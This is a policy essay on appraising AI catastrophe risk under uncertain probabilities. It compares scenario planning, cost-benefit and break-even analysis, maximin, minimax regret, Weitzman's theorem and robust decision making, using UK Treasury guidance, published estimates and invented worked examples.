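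Worst-case planning starts from one scenario. Planners estimate what responding to it would require and compare that with what they have. If an AI incident would take 500 engineers two weeks to fix and the country could find only 200, the gap is 300, and a measure ranks highly if it closes much of that gap. Officials consider probability when choosing the scenario, excluding highly unlikely variations, but not when ranking measures. The ranking also ignores cost, so it can't show whether 300 more engineers are worth paying for.

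### A worked example

Suppose that an AI incident in the next two years could take three forms, and that there is an 89% chance of no incident. The figures in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | £0.5 billion | £0.05 billion |
| Reasonable worst case | 1% | £20 billion | £0.2 billion |
| Extreme | 0.05% | £2,000 billion | £1 billion |

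The extreme loss is about two-thirds of the UK's annual GDP. Officials who treat it as a highly unlikely variation will leave it out of the scenario, and so omit 80% of the expected loss.

Ministers can choose between two measures that each cost £0.3 billion over the two years. Measure A trains staff to work without AI and keeps trusted copies of records, so services recover faster and the worst-case loss halves. Measure B tightens the testing and security of the most capable models, which halves the chance of the extreme outcome.

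The planner picks A because B doesn't change the scenario, while the economist picks B because of its expected benefit. A halves the worst-case loss, which saves £10 billion with a probability of 1%, so its expected benefit is £0.1 billion, a third of its cost. B cuts the probability of a £2,000 billion loss by 0.025 percentage points, an expected benefit of £0.5 billion.

The economist's answer depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. The table shows what happens to B when it changes.

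| Chance of the extreme outcome | Benefit of A | Benefit of B | Result of the cost-benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | £0.1 billion | £0.05 billion | Both fail, and A is the better of the two |
| 0.01% | £0.1 billion | £0.1 billion | Both fail equally |
| 0.03% | £0.1 billion | £0.3 billion | B breaks even |
| 0.05% | £0.1 billion | £0.5 billion | B passes |

B is worth its cost if the chance is 0.05% (1 in 2,000) but not if it is 0.005% (1 in 20,000), and an official could not determine from historical records which figure is right for a new technology. The planner chooses A in every row. This advice is more stable, but only because the planner ignores the probability, which matters most to the economist.

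The planner can reply that an economist who includes remote outcomes can justify almost anything. Including a 0.01% chance of a £20,000 billion loss would raise the expected loss by £2 billion, more than the other three outcomes contribute together, and nobody could prove the figure wrong. A cut-off prevents this abuse but also excludes real dangers, and a planner who never looks beyond it cannot tell real dangers from invented ones.

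A could be worth more than the table suggests, because staff who can work without AI would also be useful in the extreme case. To cover the rest of its cost, A would have to save £400 billion in that case, a fifth of the loss (0.05% × £400 billion = £0.2 billion). Backup records seem unlikely to save that much, but a planner whose scenario stops at £20 billion would have no reason to check.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two methods serve different decision-makers. A hospital manager needs to know whether the hospital could cope, and has no power to change how a company tests its models. B doesn't change the 1% chance of the worst case, so the manager faces the same problem whether or not ministers buy it. A minister deciding whether to impose a rule on AI companies needs to know whether the harm it prevents is worth the cost, and can't work that out from a list of missing engineers.

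Worst-case planning and cost-benefit analysis can also be used together on measure A. A smaller version costing £0.05 billion, with copies of the most important records and a short training course, might deliver £0.08 billion of the benefit. It would then pass the cost-benefit test, which the full version fails. But a planner would have to work through the scenario in detail to find out which records a hospital cannot do without.

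### Rare losses under the Treasury's rules

British officials are supposed to test spending and regulation with cost-benefit analysis. In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising proposals, the Treasury asks analysts for a central estimate with a range around it. The central estimate is usually the most likely value, but sometimes the expected value. Analysts can also give a P90, the value that outcomes exceed only one time in ten.

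These choices matter a great deal for a risk like the one in the example, where the most likely loss is zero, the P90 is £0.5 billion, and the expected loss is £1.25 billion. An official could follow the guidance, report a central estimate with a 90% range, and leave out both the reasonable worst case and the extreme. The Treasury warns that these ranges often miss "tail risks", rare outcomes with disproportionate costs, such as a pandemic. It asks analysts to consider such risks "proportionately", which leaves them to judge how much analysis an unlikely catastrophe deserves.

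The Treasury also tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its benefits fall below some multiple of its costs, since some important benefits cannot be priced. It lets ministers take their appetite for risk into account too. A minister could therefore fund Measure A despite the poor result, on the grounds that people value knowing their hospital will stay open. But the minister would have to make that argument openly rather than simply cite the scenario.

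The Treasury's method also accounts for catastrophe in its discount rate, which reduces the value of future benefits by 3.5% a year. According to the *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, 1 percentage point of that is an allowance for catastrophic risk, such as natural disasters unconnected with the proposal. On its own, this allowance takes about a quarter off the value of a benefit 30 years away. That makes sense for a new road, which might not survive that long, but less sense for a measure meant to make catastrophes less likely, because the rate stays the same however well the measure works. The effect is negligible over two years, but it would matter for a gradual loss of control.

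### Published estimates for an AI catastrophe

Economists have begun to apply these methods to AI, mostly to the extreme outcomes that registers leave out. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of national income a society should spend if AI might kill everyone. The main calculation assumes that:

- there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period
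- spending can remove at most half of that risk
- spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- a life is worth $10 million, a standard figure in American policy
- future generations count for nothing

Jones starts by calculating that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person in the US (about $85,000). After adjusting for how well the spending works, the model puts the best amount at 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

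The best amount to spend falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if society also values one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very small or safety work did little to reduce it.

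These results look too high given their assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it would cost $85,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so on these figures the best amount to spend is nothing.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones measures income in ten-year periods but enters the value of a life as 180 single years of consumption. This makes a life ten times as valuable, relative to income, as Jones intended. If both are in ten-year periods, the same formula recommends no spending unless the risk is above about 2.4%. Many estimates of the risk are higher than that, so the formula can still support large spending. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers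 in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected formula recommends spending about 8% of GDP a year. But a 1% risk no longer justifies spending unless safety work is considerably more effective than Jones assumed.

Nobody knows how effective this spending would be. No data support the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and Jones tried values from 0% to 99% in the simulations. The model also estimates total spending without breaking it down by measure, so a minister can't use it to judge whether a particular testing rule is a good use of money.

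In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on catastrophic risks. Their argument doesn't rely on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They think this is an advantage because one prominent longtermist argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which no democratic government could adopt as policy.

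### Whether to build the technology at all

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked whether a planner acting for everybody should allow AI that can do all human work and takes over the main decisions. The economy would grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if this went well, but everyone would die immediately if it went badly.

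In the April 2026 version of their paper, the planner accepts this gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. This break-even probability is for the technology itself, and it is extremely sensitive to risk aversion, which in their model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
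|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

These huge differences arise because wellbeing has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. People in the model are already close to that ceiling, so even extremely fast growth adds very little, while extinction would eliminate all their wellbeing. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, so the prospect of unlimited wealth can make up for a serious risk of extinction. Two governments that agreed about AI, including a 5% risk of extinction, could therefore reach opposite decisions if they used different coefficients. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individuals find values above 1, but they caution that people's attitudes to their own spending may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction.

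They also estimated the value of making the technology safe. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption, every year forever, to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. This is the value of removing the risk completely, so it sets an upper limit on sensible spending. A real safety programme would remove only part of the risk and be worth correspondingly less.

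Risk aversion changes the worked example too. A loss of £2,000 billion in one year would leave the country with a third of its normal income, and people would suffer far more from losing the last pounds than the first. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which Jones uses, the loss counts about three times as much as it does in money terms. B's break-even probability then falls from 0.03% to about 0.01%. The £20 billion loss is less than 1% of GDP, so this adjustment barely affects A.

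### Choosing between safety measures on a fixed budget

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between making its models more capable (50%), serving customers (45%) and safety research (5%). To avoid having to decide how much safety is worth, Gan has a regulator set a limit on how much service customers can lose and then look for the safest way to use that allowance.

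If customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during an 18-month period of rapid progress, moving computing power from them to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. These probabilities follow from one scenario and are not forecasts. Gan doesn't weigh the lost services against the lives saved.

However, the starting probability made very little difference to which policy was best. At both 75% and 25%, taking the computing power from customers came within one percentage point of the best policy tested. Similarly, if one measure halves the chance of a disaster and another, at the same price, cuts it by a third, the first is better whatever the chance is. Officials can therefore rank measures that address the same outcome without agreeing how likely it is. They need the probability to decide whether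 to spend the money at all, or to compare measures that address different outcomes, as with A and B.

Gan's ranking also depends on factors such as whether customers could use the computing power that a company frees up when it stops developing stronger models. If they couldn't, they would lose little by getting it later, and slowing capability research for the sake of safety would require a smaller sacrifice.

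Some economists distrust cost-benefit analysis when good probabilities are lacking. In his May 2026 *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the minister Andrew Leigh accepted that expected values are hard to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities. He still thought that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would be worse, because it would leave no disciplined way to think about the scale of the loss. The problem with Jones's units gives his view some support, since readers can find the mistake when the assumptions are stated but cannot check a vague statement that extinction would be very bad.

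### How officials assessed the cyber Bill

DSIT's impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), shows how officials handle rare, severe harm. It covers the Bill as introduced, before the October 2026 amendment on AI. DSIT put a monetary value on most of the costs but none of the benefits, because it could not estimate how many attacks the rules would prevent. The Bill's net value of minus £1.2 billion over ten years therefore includes only costs, and isn't evidence that the Bill is a bad idea.

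DSIT used a break-even calculation to fill the gap. It estimated that the rules would cost data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT £120 million a year. An average attack on a large firm in the information sector costs the firm about £1.1 million, so the rules would cover their cost if they prevented 109 such attacks a year. There are 852 of these firms, so the rules would have to prevent an attack on about one in eight of them each year.

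The result is less convincing for companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand. DSIT expected the rules to cover 11 of them and found that they would have to avoid 11 attacks a year in total, an average of one each, which seems implausible.

But the reason for regulating these companies is that an attack on one could disrupt the electricity grid, and the calculation includes only the cost to the company. Elsewhere in the assessment, DSIT cites an estimate that an attack on London's electricity distribution could cost the economy between £21 million and £111 million. Rules costing £5 million a year would be worth having if they prevented one such attack every 22 years at the higher figure, or one every four years at the lower.

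The break-even calculation used only the costs of average attacks, although the government had much worse scenarios available. An official study by the consultancy KPMG put the cost of a week-long cyber incident on the railways at £1.8 billion, according to *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy*, by the technology trade body techUK. The government published that study to support the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Office for Budget Responsibility has estimated that an attack on critical infrastructure could add more than £30 billion to government borrowing, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025).

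The two methods would have been easy to combine. The Bill costs businesses about £138 million a year. If its only benefit were preventing railway incidents of that size, it would break even by preventing one every 13 years. For attacks that cost the economy £30 billion, preventing one about every 220 years would be enough. The second figure is only illustrative, because extra borrowing isn't the same as economic loss. The Bill would also prevent some ordinary attacks. Preventing fifty a year, at £1.1 million each, would cover £55 million of the annual cost, leaving £83 million to be covered by preventing severe incidents.

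Average costs are a poor guide when losses are as uneven as in cyber security. The 2024 attack on the NHS supplier Synnovis cost the company £32.7 million, as much as 68 average attacks on large healthcare firms. That figure excludes the harm to patients, who had more than 11,000 appointments and procedures postponed. In *The value of resilience*, a government publication about financial firms, KPMG models a plausible worst-case ransomware loss of almost £466 million for a large firm, with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring. That chance alone adds £4.7 million to the firm's expected loss, over four times the average cost that DSIT used for information firms. This comparison is only rough because the sectors and methods differ.

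DSIT tested its result by raising and lowering the average cost of an attack by 20%, which moved the break-even point from 109 attacks to 91 or 136. A 20% range is far too narrow for losses that can be hundreds of times the average. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the quality of impact assessments, raised a similar concern about the cost estimates in its July opinion, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025). It questioned whether changes of 20% were arbitrary and asked for better-informed tests. But it rated the assessment fit for purpose and accepted the break-even analysis in place of a monetary estimate of the benefits. A department proposing rules for AI could therefore reasonably expect to use the same approach.

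It would, however, have to allow for changes in the number and cost of attacks. DSIT acknowledged that its break-even points were a snapshot that ignored any future rise in either. A year later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. That gives the rules more attacks to prevent, so the Bill is probably better value than when DSIT assessed it, provided the rules work against attackers who use AI.

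### Break-even analysis with a scenario

A worst-case scenario supplies something that a cost-benefit analysis of AI usually lacks, a carefully argued estimate of the loss. Officials normally know roughly what a measure costs. They can then work out how likely the scenario would have to be for the measure to be worthwhile:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the expected loss removed × loss in the scenario)

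For Measure B this is £0.3 billion ÷ (0.5 × £2,000 billion), or 0.03%. Ministers then only have to decide whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below 0.03%, which is still not easy but is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

Published estimates can help with that decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports estimates of at least a 5% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 for each of 24 AI risks, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce them. For weapons and cyber attacks the estimate was 12%. If the 5% were fifty times too high, the chance over two years would still be about 0.05%, and B would pass, provided a catastrophe in the experts' sense would cost the UK anything like £2,000 billion. The 24 figures can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several of the risks.

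The share of the loss that a measure removes is just as uncertain as the probability, but gets less attention. If most of the danger comes from models that foreign companies build, a British rule might remove 2% of the risk instead of half. That would raise B's break-even probability 25-fold, to 0.75%. An official who wanted B to pass could choose an optimistic share as easily as an optimistic probability, so an honest assessment would show the break-even probability for several shares.

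The same formula works for readiness. Suppose that a serious incident caused by AI agents would cost £500 million, and that a £10 million programme of shutdown drills and backup records would halve the loss. The programme breaks even if the chance of the incident is 4%. Officials could then use the register's likelihood scores to sort measures. The programme's expected benefit would exceed its cost anywhere in the band for a score of 4 (a 5–25% chance) and fall short of it anywhere in the band for a score of 2 (0.2–1%). At a score of 3 (1–5%), the expected benefit would be between £2.5 million and £12.5 million, so officials would need a better estimate of the likelihood before they could decide.

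Sorting measures this way works less well for the most extreme outcomes, because the lowest likelihood score covers every probability under 0.2%. Measure B is well worth its cost at 0.05% but fails the cost-benefit test at 0.005%, and both probabilities get the same score.

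## Can scenarios guide AI policy when probabilities are unreliable?

Scenarios can partly guide AI policy when probabilities are unreliable. A government can use them to find where its plans would fail and which precautions would help in many different futures. It can't use them to decide how much to spend, and someone has to judge what is plausible before writing one. UK officials avoided probabilistic assessment in the Chronic Risks Analysis because they thought it less effective for long-running risks. Experts' probability estimates for AI are also very far apart, which is a further reason for caution.

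### How far apart the estimates are

In 2023, researchers surveyed AI specialists about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. An economist using the mean instead of the median would value the same safety measure more than three times as highly. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a very similar question and gave a mean of 50.5%. People who attend such an event may well be worried already, so this figure is better evidence of the audience's views than of the actual risk.

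Estimates from well-known AI researchers differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 46% from Paul Christiano and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy. Many experts don't say what period they have in mind, and some mean extinction while others include permanent disempowerment. Two people who say 10% and 50% may therefore disagree more or less than it seems.

Language models' answers agree much more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models probably learned from much of the same writing.

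### Maximin and the reasonable worst case

Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing without probabilities. The most cautious is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table shows maximin applied to an invented choice about AI, with national gains and losses in billions of pounds.

| Option | AI proves safe | Serious accidents | Catastrophe | Worst outcome |
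|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | +500 | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Compulsory testing | +450 | +200 | −300 | −300 |
| Ban on the most capable models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects the ban because it never leads to a loss. It would do so even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a billion, or if safe AI were worth a hundred times as much.

A reasonable worst case also focuses on bad outcomes, but officials first discount the highly unlikely ones. If they judge the catastrophe highly unlikely, they delete its column. The worst outcomes are then a gain of £100 billion with no new rules, £200 billion with testing and nothing with a ban, so testing is now the best option under the same rule. The policy changed because officials made a judgement about probability before applying the rule. A planner who says that AI's probabilities are unknowable can't consistently exclude a particular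 AI catastrophe as too unlikely.

Maximin has the opposite problem, because anyone can change which policy it selects by adding an unlikely disaster. Suppose dangerous AI built abroad would cost the country £1,100 billion if a ban had left the country without AI defences, and £900 billion otherwise. The ban now has the worst outcome in the table, so maximin selects testing.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. First, people may be unable to assign precise probabilities and choose to act as if the odds were unfavourable. Second, they may give extra weight to worse outcomes, whatever the odds. Flood planners have good data, so they mostly need the second reason. The argument that scenarios suit AI because its probabilities are poorly known depends on the first, so it would weaken as the evidence improved.

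### When maximin is defensible

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generally opposes maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he called it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it would probably make people worse off, but he allowed some exceptions. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), he examined the most difficult exception, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

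The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has a narrower rule for such cases, based on conditions that John Rawls set out in his theory of justice. Gardiner (2004) would take precautions against the worst case if people:

- lack probabilities they can rely on
- care little about what they might gain by taking the risk
- face outcomes they can't accept

Gardiner argued that climate change met all three conditions. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that if cutting emissions cost 2% of national income forever, Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060. Gardiner thought people could reasonably care little about a loss of that size when the alternative might be a catastrophe.

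AI meets the second condition much less easily. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases altogether would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner's conditions therefore give little support to a ban, but they could support a measure such as compulsory incident reporting, which would preserve almost all of those gains. It makes more sense to apply the conditions to one measure at a time than to AI as a whole.

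This may seem to make the rule trivial. Sunstein says anyone would pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, but governments mostly argue about expensive precautions. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, so applying his version means judging plausibility, much as choosing a reasonable worst case does. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

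Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. In one of his examples, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would require a ban, but he would allow the technology because the possible loss is small. Officials can use this test with only a rough idea of how large the gains and losses could be. For AI, the severity of extinction favours maximin, though the size of the possible benefits counts against it.

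His most practical objection is that a country facing 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend its whole budget on eliminating one or two of them and have nothing left for lesser disasters with a 90% chance of happening. Ministers could face the same problem if they applied maximin to AI, since they would then have to explain why they were not also applying it to pandemics.

Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare, though, because people can usually give a range for a risk, such as 1% to 5%. He also concludes that strong precautions are reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more evidence would be unwise.

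### Minimax regret

Minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as losses. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any option would have produced in that future. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. These are the regrets for the first table, again in billions of pounds.

| Option | AI proves safe | Serious accidents | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
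|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compulsory testing | 50 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Ban on the most capable models | 500 | 200 | 0 | 500 |

The rule favours testing because a ban would forgo £500 billion if AI proved safe. This seems a better way to treat a technology that could be very valuable, but the result depends on estimates of the benefits. If safe AI brought only £250 billion with no new rules and £200 billion with testing, the ban's largest regret would fall to £250 billion and the rule would favour the ban.

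British planners already use a looser version of this idea. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes how the electricity system operator publishes four energy scenarios up to 2050, which differ in how fast the country cuts carbon and how much society changes. Planners use them to find network investments they would be unlikely to regret. Officials could write similar scenarios for AI by varying how fast models improve and how heavily essential services rely on them. Trusted backup records would probably be useful in every scenario.

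### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman used probabilities but reached a conclusion almost as cautious as maximin. Cost-benefit analysis normally works if ignoring the rarest outcomes barely changes the result. Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this condition can fail when a risk has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome becomes more extreme.

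Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing £1 billion, which is an expected loss of £0.1 billion. If each tenfold larger loss is a fifth as likely as the one before, the next expected losses are £0.2 billion, £0.4 billion and £0.8 billion, and the total grows without limit. If each is a hundredth as likely, the next expected losses are £0.01 billion and £0.001 billion, and the total never reaches £0.12 billion. An official adding up these losses can safely stop after a few steps in the second case, but in the first the total depends on where they stop.

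According to Weitzman's "dismal theorem", past experience can't supply enough evidence about extremes to rule out a catastrophe. If people are also averse enough to ruin, the expected harm is infinite unless somebody sets a limit on how bad the catastrophe can be. That limit then largely determines how much a society should pay to avoid the catastrophe.

In one of his examples, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. A simple calculation gives the same answer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, wellbeing is −1 divided by consumption. Normal consumption of 1 gives a wellbeing of −1, and a catastrophe as bad as losing 99.9% of consumption gives −1,000. The average is 0.995 × (−1) + 0.005 × (−1,000), or about −6. A person certain to have one-sixth of normal consumption would be equally well off, so avoiding the gamble is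 worth five-sixths of consumption, or about 83%. The answer would be 33% if the catastrophe were only as bad as losing 99% of consumption and 98% if it were as bad as losing 99.99%, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between the three cases.

Weitzman objected to treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero, and called the usual cut-offs in climate economics arbitrary. The same objection applies to discounting highly unlikely variations of a national emergency. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible nightmares, but considered climate change more worrying. One of his reasons was that large asteroid impacts, unlike climate disasters, have a well-known and tiny rate. The rate of AI catastrophes is not well known either, so this reason does not apply to them.

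### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted that rare events can matter enormously but thought the theorem relied on very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that a fat tail alone isn't enough to produce the theorem's result. The second series above also has a fat tail, but its total converges. The theorem also requires people to regard ruin as infinitely bad, and such people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it would hit the Earth. Real societies tolerate some very small risks of disaster because removing them would be ruinously expensive.

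Nordhaus also looked for a sufficiently fat tail in economic history, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated that the theorem would apply only if the coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, while the economic models of AI in the previous section mostly use 1.5 or 2. But wars and swings in commodity prices caused most of the worst falls, and the countries survived them, so these falls are poor evidence about AI. For climate change, Nordhaus could use ice cores to set an upper limit on how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide. He also listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that deserve careful attention, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

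For planners, the most useful part of his reply is a test of whether a cut-off is safe. Suppose that preparing for the worst earthquake in 100 years means building at least 100 metres from a fault. Planners can repeat the analysis for 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the distance hardly changes, they can stop. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, they have no good reason to stop at any of those figures. Officials could test an AI scenario the same way, by writing a harsher version and checking whether they would change the plan.

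The answer may depend on the plan. Nordhaus observed that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts would not affect which policy to choose. Similarly, the possibility of human extinction does not affect how many backup records a hospital should keep, but it could greatly affect how much the government spends on testing frontier models.

### Radical uncertainty and false precision

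Mervyn King, a former Governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay wrote in their book *Radical Uncertainty* that attaching a subjective probability to every possible event leads to "spurious precision". Kay gave the example of Covid-19 in an article of the same name. Many people expected a pandemic at some point, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask how likely one was to break out in Wuhan in December 2019. He also argued that different guesses about the same thing do not make a probability distribution, which is a good reason not to treat the spread of answers in an AI survey as one.

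Kay would start from a "reference narrative", a realistic account of how a plan should unfold, and then look for events that could derail it. A good plan can cope with many of these events, including some that nobody predicted. He recommends modularity, so that one part can fail without bringing down the rest, and redundancy, or more capacity than seems necessary. A hospital could apply both to AI agents by separating those that book appointments from those that handle prescriptions, and by having enough staff to do either job by hand.

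Followers of the statistician L. J. Savage reply that people's choices reveal probabilities even if they deny having any. Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent could accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Kay answers that sensible people refuse most bets. Sunstein adds that somebody could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, who may have no idea of the real odds.

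Ministers, however, can't refuse to bet on AI risks, because doing nothing is also a choice. A minister who rejects a cheap measure against a huge loss is acting as if the loss were very unlikely. Writing down a probability at least lets others criticise it. Kay's question about Wuhan is also much narrower than the one in the UK register. UK officials estimate a 5–25% chance of a severe pandemic anywhere within five years, a range that could be wrong but isn't spuriously precise.

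### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems like these. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Conventional analysts try to agree on probabilities before choosing a policy, whereas robust decision making starts with a proposed policy and looks for the conditions in which it would fail. The method combines scenarios with probabilistic risk analysis, according to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*.

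Decision-makers first agree on their aims, options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer to test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common and describe those conditions as a few scenarios. Everyone then revises the options, often by adding warning signs to watch for and actions to take if the signs appear, and the analysts test them again.

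An early study compared carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures. The researchers varied 30 uncertain inputs, including the cost of new technology and how quickly people learned about it. Combining taxes and subsidies was robust, meaning that it did well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

The next table applies the idea to the AI example on a very small scale. It splits the catastrophe in two and adds the disaster caused by foreign AI. It also adds a fourth option, in which the government requires testing and can halt development if agreed warning signs appear. Regrets are in billions of pounds, and a result counts as acceptable if its regret is no more than £100 billion.

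| Option | AI proves safe | Serious accidents | Catastrophe after warnings | Catastrophe without warning | Foreign AI disaster | Acceptable futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Testing | 50 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 3 |
| Ban | 500 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2 |
| Testing with a power to halt | 70 | 20 | 80 | 300 | 0 | 4 |

Testing with a power to halt does acceptably in more futures than any other option. The table also shows that it is weak against a catastrophe that arrives without warning, so officials would next look for a measure that helps in that future. Comparing options this way is more useful for improving a plan than arguing about whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 16%.

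But counting futures reintroduces probabilities, because counting each future equally in effect treats them all as equally important. Having no new rules scores as well as testing here, although its worst failures cost over three times as much, and it would score even higher if somebody split the safe future into two. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether philosophers can justify choosing the option that is good enough across many futures, and discusses two challenges to the idea.

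The method also needs a model that connects policies to results. Economists had decades of data on growth and energy use for the carbon study. Nobody has a tested model of how people might lose control of AI, so a thousand computer runs could all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

### How a vivid scenario can mislead

People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although adding details can't make a story more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be a "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than a "bank teller". That answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

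Another of their experiments used a scenario that could appear in a risk register. One group gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people in the following year. A second group gave 3.1% to a California earthquake causing such a flood. Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. One group put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations at 0.14%, while another gave 0.47% to a version that also included a Soviet invasion of Poland.

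An AI scenario with a named supplier, a locked hospital database and a failed shutdown could have the same effect on a minister. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 33% chance. But dismissing the danger because one story is unlikely would also be a mistake. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance, the chance of disaster is nearly 10%. Officials can reduce both errors by treating the story as one example of all the events at least that bad, which is the approach used for the register's likelihood scores.

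The choice of scenario can also be political. A department that promotes the AI industry has a reason to prefer an incident that existing arrangements could handle, and an agency that wants money for a response team has a reason to prefer one that they couldn't. Neither has to lie, because either scenario could count as "reasonable". Probabilities can be abused for political ends too, since opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it instead of discussing the policy.

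Some techniques can limit bias in the choice of scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends red teaming, in which a separate group tries to defeat a plan, partly because it helps people overcome their biases. Officials could also publish the scenarios they rejected and explain why. Neither step would let them rank spending priorities using scenarios alone.

### Several scenarios with rough probabilities

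The Covid-19 Inquiry asked for more scenarios. Giving each one a rough range of probabilities would make them more useful for decisions. Officials would only need to know whether the best option changes within that range, as with a break-even probability.

The first table shows how this could work. Suppose that, if there is no catastrophe, AI is nine times as likely to prove safe as to cause serious accidents. The option with the highest expected value is then no new rules if the chance of catastrophe is below about 5%, testing if it is between 5% and 59%, and a ban if it is above 59%. A minister who heard 10% from one adviser and 46% from another could choose testing without deciding who was right. A disagreement between 2% and 10% would matter much more because the two estimates favour different options, so better evidence would be worth gathering in that case.

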